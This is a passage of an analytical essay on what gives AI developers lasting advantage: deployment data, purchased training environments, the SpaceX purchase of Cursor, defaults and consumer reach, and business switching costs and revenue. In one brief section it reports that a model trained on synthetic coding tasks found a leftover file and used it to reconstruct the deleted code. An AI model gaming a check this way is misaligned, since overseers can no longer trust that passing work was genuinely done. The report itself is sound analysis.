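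Web search shows the same pattern, and economists have studied it for longer. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) examined what happened when Yahoo cut the time it kept search records from 13 months to three, and Microsoft's Bing from 18 months to six. It found little evidence that search results became less accurate. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2022) found that data mattered more. It kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied the amount of data the engine could use. With enough data, the engine's results were about as good as Google's, and the two differed mainly on less popular searches.

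The two findings are consistent, because another year of old records adds little for a common query that a search engine has already handled millions of times, but an engine with few users may never have received a rare one. The comparison with AI is loose. A language model can apply what it learns from one task to others, so it may need fewer examples of each, and the returns from more user data would then diminish sooner.

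Some AI researchers expect the opposite. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that wider deployment gives a richer signal, with no obvious limit, because the world keeps producing new situations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that models trained on real conversations satisfied individual users better than strong alternatives did. Its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, so they did not test the major gains it predicts from a continuous cycle. Neither paper shows how the benefit changes as a developer goes from a million users to a hundred million.

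The trend towards longer jobs could favor large developers. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback will then be clearer, because the user judges finished work, but there will be less of it per token the model produces.

### What a follower can buy instead

A follower can get training material without users by training on a rival's outputs or by buying environments, which are simulated workspaces where agents practice. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January. A copy of a website often cost about $20,000. OpenAI had bought hundreds, which suggests a bill of several million dollars, but a developer can reuse each copy for later models. Kourabi and Patel believe purchased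 environments played a huge part in the improvement of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Exclusive contracts with leading developers can delay a follower's purchases, but as Lambert observed, followers often get the same environments later at a discount.

Experts can supply the judgment that users would otherwise provide. Doctors, lawyers and accountants write tasks for specialist agencies, along with reference answers and grading rules. Kourabi and Patel put the annual revenue of Surge, one such agency, at close to $1 billion, and think it sells to both Chinese and American developers. Tasks that experts invent are cleaner than real ones and easier to grade, but they cost far more than sessions that customers pay for. They also reflect what experts think people need, which may differ from what users ask for.

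Synthetic tasks are even cheaper. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes taking a working program, deleting one feature and asking the model to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass again. Cursor has a lot of data from real programmers, yet it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Synthetic tasks also have loopholes. In one case the model found a file left over from before the deletion and used it to work out the missing code.

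Public code is another source of training tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe an automatic process that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects and kept 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Anyone can draw on public code, but few other occupations publish so much of their work, and even fewer have tests that show whether the work is correct.

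To get data on office work, a follower might buy a failed company's files. In August 2026 Google bid $10 million for the digital records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, according to the blog essay on data flywheels. These records show how people at an airline worked together, but not how anyone corrected an AI agent, and no new records will be added to them.

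A developer that has the data may also fail to use it. Google's office software has an enormous number of users, but in January Kourabi and Patel thought Google had yet to train Gemini properly on how people use it. They blamed internal politics as well as technical difficulty.

### SpaceX and Cursor

The most expensive substitute is to buy a product that already has users, as SpaceX did with Cursor. SpaceX had merged in February 2026 with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In April it announced a partnership with Cursor that included an option to buy the startup for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). SpaceX decided to buy in June, and WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) noted that SpaceX had emphasized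 Cursor's reach among expert software engineers. The deal closed on August 14, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

SpaceX paid the $60 billion in its own shares for Cursor's data, along with its staff, its training methods and a business with annualized revenue of around $4 billion. Cursor got computing power, which it had lacked.

The companies were already sharing data before the sale closed. Cursor says in *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, that the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how programmers and agents work with code. Cursor adds on its forum that the training on this data came after the initial training of a new base model.

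Grok did improve sharply. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put it 16 points above Grok 4.3 on the firm's combined index, with its best results in programming and other work for agents, where Cursor's data should help most. But Grok 4.5 was also three times the size of Grok 4.3, and one of the changes looks like an effect of size. On a test of factual knowledge, it gave more correct answers than Grok 4.3 but also made confident errors at a higher rate, a combination Artificial Analysis often sees in larger models. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) also describes heavy investment in data filtering and training on hundreds of thousands of tasks, either of which could explain part of the gain.

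Grok 4.6 is slightly better evidence. It came out a little over a month after Grok 4.5 and scored 5 points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to the blog essay, Grok 4.6 used the same base model, so size can't explain the difference, but it also had longer training, new examples and more practice as an agent. The essay concludes that public information can't separate the effect of Cursor's data from the effect of extra computing, and I know of nothing that contradicts this.

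Two further details make the gain harder to trace. CursorBench would have been the most relevant test, but Cursor left it out of the published results because an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally been included in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage. Cursor also sold access to other companies' models, so some of the sessions may contain those models' output. Any benefit from those sessions would come from imitating a rival's model rather than from learning what users want.

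Part of Grok's performance may also depend on its own harness. On the programming test DeepSWE, SpaceXAI reports 62% for Grok 4.5 in the company's harness and 53% in mini-SWE-agent. The three leading rivals each scored about 3 or 4 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in their own harnesses. The two sets of results come from slightly different versions of the test, but the contrast is consistent with Grok having learned to work in one product.

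A company that buys a popular product may not keep its users or their data. Ehsan (2026) observes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that programmers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. SpaceX renamed it Grok Build on November 30, and rivals could now restrict its access to their models. Customers may also worry about where their code goes. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry before the August release of a Grok agent, though the existence of an inquiry does not establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

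### How large the advantage is

The only direct measurement here of a live training cycle is Cursor's, which shows improvements of 2% to 3% in how users respond. Cursor had every reason to present the method at its best. Repeated cycles might add up to more, but the company's heavy use of synthetic tasks suggests that live data supplements other training rather than replacing it. Having few users therefore probably doesn't put a well-funded follower far behind in general ability. The advantage of having many users is likely to be larger for long, unusual jobs inside companies' own systems, where public text is scarce and simulations are hardest to build, but nobody has published a good measurement for that kind of work.

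A developer could measure how much deployment data improves a model by training several copies of the same base model with the same amount of compute. Four copies would get none, 1%, 10% and all of the deployment data, with simulated tasks making up the difference. A fifth would get purchased environments and expert work instead. The developer would then assign users to the copies at random and check whether each piece of work was still in use a month later, which is a better sign of quality than whether the user liked it at the time. About 10,000 sessions per copy would be enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points in the share of work still in use.

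If the copy with 1% of the data did nearly as well as the copy with all of it, even a small product would supply most of the data a follower needs. If the gap widened on rare and difficult jobs, the number of users would matter much more. The developer should also test the copies on private tasks from organizations that contributed no data, to see whether the model had improved at the work or only adapted to its existing customers.

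## Consumer reach and ownership of platforms

A developer can have the best model without having the most users. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on Epoch AI's index, but far more people use ChatGPT, and Google and Meta each claim a billion monthly users for their assistants. Google and Meta have a large advantage in reaching users because they own products that people already use every day.

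### Ways to gain users

A default is the option people get if they do nothing, such as the assistant that opens when they hold down a button on their phone. A developer can make its assistant the default on its own devices or pay another company to make it the default on theirs. It can also preinstall an app without making it the default, or bundle an assistant with a search engine or office software. A social network can list an assistant alongside a user's friends. All of these save people from having to find and install an assistant, so one can gain users even if a better one is easy to get.

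Saved history helps a developer keep users. An assistant that knows someone's job, diet and half-finished projects can give more useful answers than a new one running an equally good model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users gradually use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of work, so they probably have more to lose by leaving. But history became easier to move in 2026, when Anthropic and Google both released tools that import a user's memories from a rival assistant.

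### User numbers

OpenAI counts the people who use ChatGPT each week, while most other companies count monthly users. The two counts differ greatly for a product that people use only occasionally. If everyone opened an app exactly once a month, its weekly count would be about a quarter of its monthly count.

At the start of December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives Google's figure for monthly users of the Gemini app. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collects figures for Meta AI, whose owner has published no total since May 2025, and for Claude, whose owner has never published one. The other figures in the table come from Microsoft and QuestMobile, a Chinese firm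 that measures app use. They are more than a year old, and the Chinese market has been changing quickly.

| Assistant | Users | Counted | Date | Who counted | How people come to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly | December 2026 | OpenAI | Mostly by choice |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | Monthly | October 2026 | Google | By choice or already on an Android phone |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Monthly | May 2025 | Meta | Mostly inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook |
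| Claude | 245 million | Monthly | May 2026 | Sensor Tower | Mostly by choice |
| Doubao | 157 million | Monthly | August 2025 | QuestMobile | Own app, promoted by its owner ByteDance |
| Copilot | 150 million | Monthly | October 2025 | Microsoft | Mostly inside Windows and office software, including at work |
| DeepSeek | 143 million | Monthly | August 2025 | QuestMobile | Mostly by choice; excludes other companies' apps that run its models |

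Companies also differ in what they count as use. In May 2026 the research firm Sensor Tower applied one method to several apps and estimated that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users and Gemini had 662 million, about a quarter fewer than the 900 million Google announced for Gemini that month. By these estimates, ChatGPT had 1.7 times as many users as Gemini and 4.5 times as many as Claude. These differences are much larger than those between the three companies' benchmark scores.

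### How strong defaults are

The best evidence about defaults comes from web search. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default on other companies' phones and browsers. Under one of these contracts, Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022. According to the ruling, Google had estimated in 2020 that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's devices if it were no longer the default there. Bing handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. The Edge figure overstates the effect of defaults, because many people who dislike Bing install a different browser and so aren't counted.

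*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, reports a field experiment on American desktop users. The researchers made one group of Google users actively choose a search engine, which raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. They paid another group to use Bing for two weeks, and 33% of those who accepted preferred to keep it afterwards. When they changed people's default from Google to Bing, many never changed it back.

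The choice screen had little effect, which suggests that the effort of switching is not what keeps most people with Google. Many have never properly tried Bing, and many don't pay enough attention to undo a change that someone else has made. Allcott and colleagues estimate that correcting people's beliefs about quality and removing these frictions would raise Bing's share by 15 points, a big change for Bing that would still leave Google well ahead.

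Nobody has published a comparable experiment on AI assistants. If people respond in the same way, being the default will help an assistant most when it is about as good as the one they would otherwise use, because they then have little reason to switch. Benchmark parity would therefore make owning a platform more valuable. A developer with a much better model could persuade people to switch, but one that leads by only a few points probably could not, because most users would never notice the difference.

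### Gemini in Search and on Android

Google began showing AI-written summaries above its American search results in May 2024. A year later it gave all American users AI Mode, which answers searches like a chatbot and takes follow-up questions. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes the summaries, AI Mode and ordinary search as merging into a single product. People who search with Google therefore use its AI even if they never decided to try an assistant.

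The change has not hurt Google's business so far. Search and related revenue rose 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and the number of searches grew faster than it had in five years. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, credits the AI features. *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala) reports that questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, which suggests people use it for different things.

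Google has been replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on phones. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had started paying Samsung in January to preinstall Gemini, with a fixed monthly sum for each device and a share of advertising revenue.

This testimony came from the second stage of the search case, in which Judge Mehta had to decide on remedies. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for defaults. It also wanted the remedies to cover AI, so that Google could not use the same contracts to dominate the next way of finding information. Mehta's decision of September 2, 2025 refused the sale and the ban on payments, but it did cover AI:

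- Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute the Gemini app, just as it may not for Search, Chrome or Google Assistant.
- It may not make a phone maker carry Gemini in order to get the Play Store, Android's main app shop.
- It may not stop its partners from also offering rival AI products.
- It must share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies.

In December 2025 Mehta also limited default contracts to one year, so rivals can bid for the position regularly. Google appealed the following month.

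These rules help a rival that can afford to bid or has a product phone makers want. They do much less about the platforms Google owns, because they mainly limit its contracts with other companies. Google can still put its own AI's answers at the top of its search page, a position no rival can buy.

### Apple's choice of a model for Siri

Apple has about 2.5 billion active devices but has struggled to build a competitive model. In June 2024 it announced that Siri would be able to pass difficult questions to ChatGPT, and the feature arrived that December. Siri asked users for permission before sending a question, so they knew they were using another company's product. Bloomberg reported that neither Apple nor OpenAI was paying the other at the start.

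On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would build the next generation of its models on Gemini. The models would power a more personal Siri and run on Apple's devices and private servers. Apple said it had chosen Google's technology after a careful evaluation because it was the most capable foundation. The companies did not publish a price, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

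Google has supplied a model to an enormous number of people through Siri without gaining a direct relationship with them. Apple decides what Siri looks like, what it may do on the phone and what it remembers. Apple could replace Gemini at the end of the contract, and many users might not notice.

Payments between Google and Apple show roughly what reach is worth. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in one year to be the default search engine, and Apple reportedly pays Google about a twentieth of that for a leading model. The comparison is imperfect because each search can earn advertising money immediately and a licensed model does not. Still, parity among developers can shift power to the company that controls the device. Apple could also have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic, and having several suppliers of similar quality presumably kept the price down.

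### Reach without heavy use

Microsoft put Copilot in Windows, which runs on more than a billion devices, and persuaded computer makers to add a Copilot key to their keyboards. Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models, so it could offer much the same ability as ChatGPT. Yet in October 2025 Microsoft reported 150 million monthly users across all its Copilots, including those for work, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. In August 2026 Microsoft began merging the consumer and business apps and retiring several features, according to Bishop's *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (2026). By late September it had stopped competing in personal assistants to concentrate on office work, according to InfoMoney's *Microsoft unifica Copilot e aposta tudo no mercado corporativo de IA* (2026).

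Copilot and ChatGPT use similar models, so Copilot's failure must come mostly from something else. ChatGPT came first and was better known, and many people probably had no reason to replace a product they already liked. ChatGPT has also competed with Google, even though OpenAI has no widely used phone or browser. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) cites an OpenAI executive who says ChatGPT gets about 20% as many search-like questions as Google. That is OpenAI's own comparison, and it counts each question that makes ChatGPT search the web.

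Google had a similar disappointment with its social network, Google+, which it promoted through Gmail and YouTube. When Google announced in 2018 that it would close the consumer version, it said that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, is an early test of whether a social network can do better. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published in September, describes it as an agent that helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas without being asked. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up within six weeks, and that about a quarter of them used it on a given day, which makes about 2.5 million daily users. Facebook alone had about 205 million daily users in those two countries at the end of 2023, the last date for which Meta published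 that number. Meta's apps together have 3.64 billion daily users, most of them in countries where Muse was not yet available. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data, also from the first weeks, showing that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week.

This is still a fast start for a new product, and Zuckerberg said daily use was more than twice that of Meta's Threads network at the same stage. Meta also can't give Muse to everyone at once, because an agent uses inference compute whenever it works, while adding a user to a social network costs very little. Zuckerberg said the computing needed to run Muse is very expensive. Meta is building enough capacity for more than a billion users over the next few years and hopes to cut the cost of running Muse more than tenfold within a year.

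### The power that comes with reach

A company with many users can influence what those users read. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary, but for many searches Google's own text is now all that people read.

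Agents extend this influence to what people buy. More than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it, spending over $200 per purchase on average, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on the sales Muse helps make. Meta expects Muse to earn more per person than its existing apps, which bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American user. At a fee of 3%, for example, a user would have to spend $10,000 a year through Muse for Meta to earn $300, though subscriptions and advertising would add to the revenue from fees. Meta could also be tempted to have Muse recommend whichever seller pays the most.

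Reach can matter in politics too. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Both mattered more than model size, and both tended to make the model's claims less accurate. So a trailing developer with a billion users could probably sway more people than a leading one with a hundred million, if it were willing to use its assistant that way and went undetected.

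Companies can also ask their users for political support, with mixed results. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill to force its sale. Many did, but a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and it became law the next month. President Trump later put off enforcing the law several times, so TikTok's popularity may have helped it in the end.

None of this gives a company control over what its users do. They can ignore a recommendation or stop using the product, and they have a reason to if the company abuses its position. An agent with access to someone's email and bank account is a partial exception, because it can act before its owner notices. Zuckerberg describes giving everyone an agent as a way to spread power, with "balance of power as the foundation for safety." But if billions of agents run on Meta's models and machines, Meta can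 change or withdraw all of them. Its plan for a version whose contents even Meta cannot see would protect users' privacy, but Meta could still change or withdraw the agents.

Consumer reach has not brought leadership in research either. It helps fund computing power and produces conversations that are somewhat useful for training, but Apple had to license a model, and Meta's best model trails the leaders' models despite the company's billions of users. Anthropic got the top score with a fraction of ChatGPT's audience, and it earns most of its money from businesses.

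## Business customers, switching costs and revenue

A company that builds a model into its daily work may keep paying for it after an equally good one appears. If most companies do this, two developers at benchmark parity can have very different incomes for years. But if customers switch as soon as a better or cheaper model comes out, a developer keeps its income only while its latest model is competitive.

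### How a model becomes embedded

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to handle claims. Its security staff check where the supplier stores data and who can read it, and its lawyers negotiate a contract. Engineers connect the agent to the claims database and the payment system. Someone writes instructions, tests them on a few hundred old claims and rewrites them until the results are good enough. The claims handlers learn which mistakes to look for, and after some months the insurer lets the agent pay small claims without human approval.

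A rival can easily take over part of this because suppliers share interfaces. Many accept requests in the same format, so an engineer may be able to change models by editing an address, an access key and a model name. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect models to databases and other tools, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors. The insurer can keep its connections when it changes models if they follow that standard.

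| What the insurer has built up | What a switch requires | Does a compatible interface help? |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | Checking the new supplier | No |
| Contract | New terms, and perhaps paying off a minimum commitment | No |
| Connections to internal systems | Little, if they follow a shared standard | Yes, it removes most of the work |
| Tuned instructions and tests | Rewriting the instructions; the tests carry over | Partly |
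| Staff habits | Learning the new model's mistakes | No |
| Delegated permissions | A new trial period before the agent may act alone | No |

Good tests make leaving easier, since the insurer can use them to find out within days whether a cheaper model will do. Buying through a cloud company also lowers the first two switching costs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude alongside competing models, so a company that already buys from one of them can skip much of the review and negotiation when it adopts Claude or replaces it with another model.

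Analysts disagree about how much switching costs matter. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to 12 months, while switching costs last. Its main example is Claude Code, which companies have built into the automatic systems that test and release their software. But Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* says the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is minimal.

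Both can be right, because a programmer can switch from Claude Code to OpenAI's Codex immediately, while a company has to retest an automated process before relying on a new model to run it. In a rare estimate, the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that replacing one model inside a larger system would take six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

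Switching costs, like consumer defaults, matter most when the alternatives are close. If the insurer pays $1 million a year for its model and switching costs $300,000 in staff time and testing, moving to a rival that is 10% cheaper takes three years to pay off, and by then both models will be obsolete. Moving to a rival that charges a tenth as much pays off in four months. So at benchmark parity, companies tend to keep their current supplier unless a rival is much cheaper.

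### Who businesses pay

Ramp, which sells expense-management software, can see which AI suppliers its business customers pay. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Anthropic first moved ahead in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The Decoder points out that Ramp's customers are mostly American and that Ramp's index counts who pays, not how much. A firm with a single $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. The index probably also misses many companies that get AI as part of a larger bill from Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

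Surveys can measure how much businesses spend, but investors run some of the best-known ones. In December 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, and its figures are now a year old. They also reappear in other research. PitchBook's claim that Anthropic has 54% of the business market for coding matches Menlo's number and probably comes from it.

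The ranking is very different on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use hundreds of models through one interface. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. In mid-August, the cheap GPT-5.6 Luna was third and Claude Opus 5 was ninth, according to Sacra. OpenRouter's users are the most inclined to shop around, and large companies often buy directly from a developer or a cloud service instead.

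Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. A model that processes ten billion tokens at 20 cents per million brings in $2,000, while one that processes one billion at $10 per million brings in $10,000, five times as much. OpenRouter would still rank the first model far above the second.

Anthropic has gone from far behind OpenAI in revenue to well ahead. It took in $4.6 billion in 2025, compared with $13.1 billion for OpenAI, whose accounts Cape Fear Advisors examined in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion. Its annualized revenue was more than $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI at around the same time, according to a CNBC figure cited in Bianews' *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's total includes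 consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT, so the gap in business revenue is larger.

These figures somewhat favor Anthropic. The company calculates its annual rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month's subscriptions by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). The result on October 31 was $81 billion, whereas four times the third quarter's revenue is $68 billion. Anthropic also counts the full price of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, including the part they keep, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Even so, a lead of $25 billion a year is too large for accounting alone to explain.

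### Scores and adoption

Google's Gemini 3 came out in November 2025 with some of the best benchmark scores of any model. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 4.5% of businesses in Ramp's data paid Google for AI in January, the same share as in December, while 35.9% paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic. Ramp's data probably undercounts Google, but Lambert also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have a massive lead over Google in business use for programming, and saw almost nobody using Gemini 3 in agents.

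There are two possible explanations for this. Gemini 3 may have been as good as its scores suggested, but Google may have lacked the products and sales staff to get companies to use it. Or the model may have been worse at long jobs than its scores suggested, so customers had good reason to choose other models. Either way, the scores were a bad guide to adoption, but only the first explanation would show that equally good models can differ greatly in commercial success.

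Anthropic's rise owes little to switching costs, since it started well behind. VentureBeat reports that by February 2026 it was winning about 70% of contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time, which had no existing supplier to leave. OpenAI's share of businesses barely changed in the year Anthropic's quadrupled. Many companies added a supplier rather than switching. Kharazian found that 16% paid both, up from 8% a year earlier.

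Once customers have chosen Anthropic, they tend to spend much more. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even counting those who left or cut back. Switching costs could explain this growth, but the figure could be just as high if customers were satisfied and could switch easily.

The third quarter was closer to a test. Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, after growing 144% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames the models: people disliked several versions of Opus, the rules on keeping customer data put some off Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Summer holidays may also have contributed, and no company can more than double its revenue every quarter for long. But if Mowshowitz is right, business customers respond within months to differences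 in quality that barely show up in an overall score.

Anthropic's contracts do little to stop customers from leaving. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that Anthropic is offering discounts to those who accept multi-year deals with a minimum spend. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue, less than its revenue for the previous three months.

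### Chinese models in American companies

Cost is the main reason for business customers to leave an AI developer. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian, who favors open models, told Axios in July that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks. An investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests.

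In November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published an investigation of three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It also uses them to summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The third company, Cursor's maker, built its Composer models on Moonshot's Kimi.

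Payment records suggest only a small shift toward open-weight models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI used platforms offering open-weight models in June, up from 4.5% in January. Of these, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the typical business with any AI spending. They seem to be adding cheap models for some tasks while keeping expensive ones for others.

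Nobody has a good count of how much businesses use these models. Ramp thinks its figure is too high, because the same platforms also sell closed models. The House investigation suggests it could be too low. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, and a company that runs a downloaded model on ordinary rented servers may leave no payment that Ramp would recognize.

The chairs compare the trend to the spread of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, through American phone networks. They warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. DoorDash's estimate of six months for a deeply embedded model suggests that removal could be faster, at least for a company that knows which models it uses. Many companies may not know, and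 Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that companies often set up an open model once and never replace it.

Airbnb's use of Alibaba's open-weight model gives Alibaba little power, because Alibaba neither charges for the model nor controls it. Alibaba could stop releasing new versions, which would leave Airbnb with an aging model until it switched to another. The chairs are also concerned that Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they once gave away, and that these developers' models may behave in ways ordinary tests don't catch. For now, open-weight models probably affect the balance of power among developers mainly by taking income from Anthropic and OpenAI without giving much of it to their own makers.

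### From revenue to computing power and back

A developer can use that income to get further ahead. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, describes a loop in which a developer earns money from a good model, spends it on more computing power, and uses that power to serve more customers and train a better model. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) estimates that a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 is for Anthropic and OpenAI. Until recently, investors covered the two companies' losses, but revenue now pays for a growing share of their expansion.

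In Patel's account, the leaders can outbid everyone else for computing capacity because they earn more from it. Capacity costs $10–15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. If the price rises to $20 million and a rival earns only $15 million, the rival loses $5 million per megawatt and stops buying, while Anthropic still makes $30 million. A shortage of chips would then help the leaders by driving out competitors.

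Anthropic's accounts are weaker than that best case. According to Sacra, its revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on computing in the third quarter, down from 2.08 times in the second. That spending covers research as well as serving customers. Anthropic attributes the drop mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

Price competition, which benchmark parity makes more likely, could break the loop. If two models do the same work and customers can switch easily, each developer has to cut its price until neither earns much more than its machines cost. Anthropic estimates that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third. Ramp found that the average price its customers paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September, partly because they were choosing cheaper models. At 68 cents, a developer has to sell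 69% more tokens to bring in the same revenue.

Demand for the best models could also level off. Some businesses now give employees a standard model by default because it does the job for less. Spending per employee at the top 1% of Ramp's customers fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205, though holidays may explain the drop. Lambert warns that if agents become good enough at programming, much of the leaders' business revenue could depend on customer relationships and inertia. The leaders therefore need to keep finding harder jobs that cheaper models can't do.

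Companies that use several suppliers weaken the loop further, because they can move work to whichever model offers the best value at the time. Sacra describes customers switching between Anthropic and OpenAI in this way as new models come out. A developer's revenue may therefore surge after it releases a model, then partly fall back when a competitor releases one.

The step from computing power to better models is uncertain too. Lambert notes that the top American companies have far more resources than the makers of open models, yet the gap between their models has held at roughly six months. If ten times the spending buys only a steady lead, the loop can keep a leader in front without making it dominant. A follower can also fund its models from sources other than model sales. Google, for example, can use its advertising revenue even if few businesses buy its models.

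The loop could run in reverse if customers left, because Anthropic would still owe money for computing. It has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and some of it payable whether or not it uses the capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due within a year, roughly what Anthropic now earns in a year. Its $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit would carry it through a bad quarter, but perhaps not through two or three bad years.

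### What business customers add to a developer's power

Income is the most flexible form of power a developer gets from its customers, because the developer can spend it on chips, researchers or political influence. But suppliers and investors share in it. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon owned an Anthropic stake worth $74 billion on paper in the spring, sells Anthropic computing power and resells Claude to its own customers. Cape Fear Advisors notes that either side can cancel Anthropic's deal for SpaceXAI's data centers on 90 days' notice, so a direct rival can take away some of the machines Anthropic uses to earn its income.

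A developer can also learn from its billing records which kinds of business customer are growing, even if contracts stop it from reading their documents. Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in a market where some of its customers sold products, and one of them, the contract-review company Spellbook, moved much of its spending to OpenAI. OpenAI also targeted the industry, announcing a version of its best model for law firms and legal software companies in *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026). According to Ambrogi's *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026), Microsoft in October became the fourth large AI company in five months to launch a legal product. There is no public evidence that any of these companies used customers' data to choose the market, and they could have known without private data that legal work is expensive.

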